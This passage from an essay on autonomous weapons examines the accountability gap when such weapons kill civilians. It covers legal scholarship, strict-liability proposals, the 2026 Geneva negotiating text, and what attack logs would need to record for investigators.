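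Human Rights Watch reached a similar conclusion on legal grounds in *Mind the Gap* (2015). A robot can't form criminal intent, so it can't commit a crime for which its commander could be held responsible. Victims would also struggle to sue the manufacturer, partly because American law largely protects contractors that build weapons to the government's specifications. Akkus (2020), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems Under International Law*, examines ways to close this accountability gap, including sharing responsibility between several people and extending command responsibility to machines, and finds them unworkable. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that real accountability requires meaningful human control.

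One reply to Sparrow's claim that nobody could fairly take the blame is that responsibility attaches to the decision to deploy. An officer who sends out a machine he can't predict has chosen to take that risk, much as someone who releases a dangerous dog in a park is responsible even though the dog chooses whom to bite. This reply works well against Sparrow but less well in a criminal court, where the officer's choice may amount only to recklessness. Sparrow also had more sophisticated machines in mind than a drone with a fixed list of objects to attack. With such a drone, it is much easier to say whose decision the attack was.

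Critics of the gap argument can also point out that human-controlled weapons already kill civilians without anyone going to prison, as in Uruzgan and Kabul. In May 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because intelligence officers had mistaken it for a Yugoslav arms agency. The committee at the Yugoslavia tribunal that reviewed NATO's campaign did not blame the aircrew, who had received the wrong target. It also did not think prosecutors should pursue senior leaders, because another agency had given them wrong information.

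What autonomy adds can be judged by comparing the attack with one in which a pilot watches until impact. If the pilot sincerely mistakes a farmer for a fighter, replacing the pilot with software makes little difference to a criminal case, since nobody intended to kill a civilian. A commander who deliberately sends the weapon after civilians is guilty whether a pilot or software controls it. Most of the gap in responsibility therefore comes from the requirement of intent, the way military organisations divide decisions, and reluctance to prosecute.

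Autonomy widens the gap in responsibility for cases that fall between these two. A pilot who sees a child and fires anyway could be prosecuted, and so could commanders who tolerate such pilots. If an autonomous weapon fires despite the child's presence, no subordinate has committed a crime, so Article 28 does not apply. Investigators must then ask whether anyone knew beforehand that the weapon would fire when children were present. The people who knew its test results may have worked in a company or a procurement office, while the soldier who launched it knew only what was in the manual.

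A weapon without a video link also leaves less evidence. Akkus counts the digital traces of autonomous weapons among their benefits because the traces can help bring criminals to justice. They can do this only if the weapon records the right data and the record survives.

With supervised weapons, people may also blame the wrong person. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who absorbs the blame for a system he had little control over, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. The soldier with ten seconds to veto the attack on the pickup could easily be blamed in this way. Punishing him might satisfy the public, but it would do little to change the threshold, the display or the number of munitions he had to watch.

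### Punishing recklessness, or paying without proof of fault

Making recklessness a crime at the ICC would close part of the gap. A prosecutor could charge the officer who sent a munition into the town after reading that half of its strikes there would hit civilian vehicles. But states would have to amend the Rome Statute, and an amendment to its list of crimes binds only the members that accept it. If criminal liability depended on known error rates, armies might also be tempted not to measure them. To prevent this, the law would have to treat a deliberate failure to test as reckless too.

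Rebecca Crootof, an American legal scholar, proposed a different remedy in *War Torts* (2016). A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can claim compensation. She argues that autonomous weapons can cause what would amount to serious violations of the law of war without anyone acting wilfully, and that states should be liable for this harm. The farmer's family would have to show that the army's weapon killed him unlawfully, but not which soldier or engineer was at fault.

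States have accepted liability without fault before. Under a 1972 treaty, a state that launches a space object must pay for any damage the object does on the ground, even if nobody was careless. After a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million, and the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million.

War would make such a scheme harder to run. Falling satellites are rare and easy to trace, whereas the two sides in a war may together launch thousands of drone attacks a day along a front line. Governments would dispute whose drone it was and whether the person killed was a civilian. A rich army might also treat compensation as a running cost.

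If liability without fault covered only autonomous weapons, it could make other weapons more attractive even where they would kill more people. In Wood's example of the command centre, an army might have to pay for the civilians the drone killed but not for the larger number the bomb would have killed. A better rule would cover mistaken attacks with any weapon. The families in Uruzgan and Kabul would then have had a right to compensation instead of depending on American goodwill. Governments are much less likely to agree to such a rule, because it would cost more.

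### What the Geneva text requires

Governments disagree about whether there is an accountability gap. In a March 2026 Reuters report carried by ThePrint, the chair of the Geneva talks, Robert in den Bosch, said some states wanted new rules to close these supposed gaps. The United States and Russia were among those that considered existing law sufficient.

The draft that the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems took into its 2026 sessions stated that responsibility and accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". Under the draft, states had to ensure individual accountability, partly by keeping the weapons within a responsible human chain of command, and have effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that might involve violations. The draft recommended understandable controls, guidance and training, but did not require anyone to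 keep logs.

Wording that might have supported such a duty was restored during the talks and then removed. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, recorded complaints in January that agreed language on traceability was missing. It was back by July, when the ICRC praised a draft paragraph that required the weapons' operation to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the text that governments adopted in September contains none of these four terms and also drops the references to design and development.

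The chair told the preparatory meeting that measures on responsibility and accountability remained in the text, according to a UN transcript. But in the last week he had shortened a paragraph near the end, apparently the one on internal investigations, to avoid "dictating or interfering in internal matters", according to another of the UN transcripts. He had also softened a requirement that people understand the weapon, so that it now only had to be possible to understand its use and effects. An investigator would need more, because a weapon that experts could in principle understand may still leave no record of why it attacked a particular truck.

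According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey stated for the record that "must" in the text only reflects obligations each state already has, and that nothing in the report requires states to share source code or training data. Companies and armies have good reasons to keep these secret from an enemy, but a court that can't examine them may be unable to tell a design fault from a soldier's mistake. The text may still change, because the experts will continue drafting until 2028.

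### What a log would have to record

For the attack on the pickup, a useful log would have to contain:

- the names of the people who set the target profile, search area and time limit, approved the mission and launched the weapon;
- the intelligence and test results that they had at the time;
- the software version and the confidence score at which it would attack;
- the image, score, time and position for each possible target, including those the weapon passed over;
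- every human command, warning and loss of the radio link;
- the last image before the impact, and the result of any onboard check for people.

Engineers could not tell from the score alone why the software mistook a pipe for a mortar. With the image and the same software version, they could run the detection again, changing parts of the image to see what altered the result. They could also check whether earlier tests had shown the same mistake. If so, a prosecutor would need to find out who had read those test results before the launch.

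Some of this information is difficult to save from a weapon that destroys itself. Suppose a munition records 200 bytes of data a second for forty minutes and keeps ten images of 100 kilobytes each. Sending the total of about 1.5 megabytes would take two minutes over a link that carries 100,000 bits a second. Sending only the final image would take eight seconds. A smaller, compressed image could be sent in under a second, unless the enemy was jamming the link. Any transmission might also reveal the weapon's position.

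The soldier's tablet or his headquarters can store the first three items on the list before the launch. These items cover the decisions for which people are most clearly responsible. Even if the explosion destroyed everything on board, an investigator could still learn, for example, that somebody had set the software to attack at a score of 0.6 on a road that farmers used.

The army that launched the weapon would normally hold these records, and it has an interest in losing or changing them after a strike hits the wrong target. One safeguard is to compute a short digital fingerprint of each file before the launch and deposit the fingerprint with an office outside the unit. Any later change to the file would produce a different fingerprint, so investigators could detect it without the army having to reveal the contents in advance. The army could still refuse to hand over the file.
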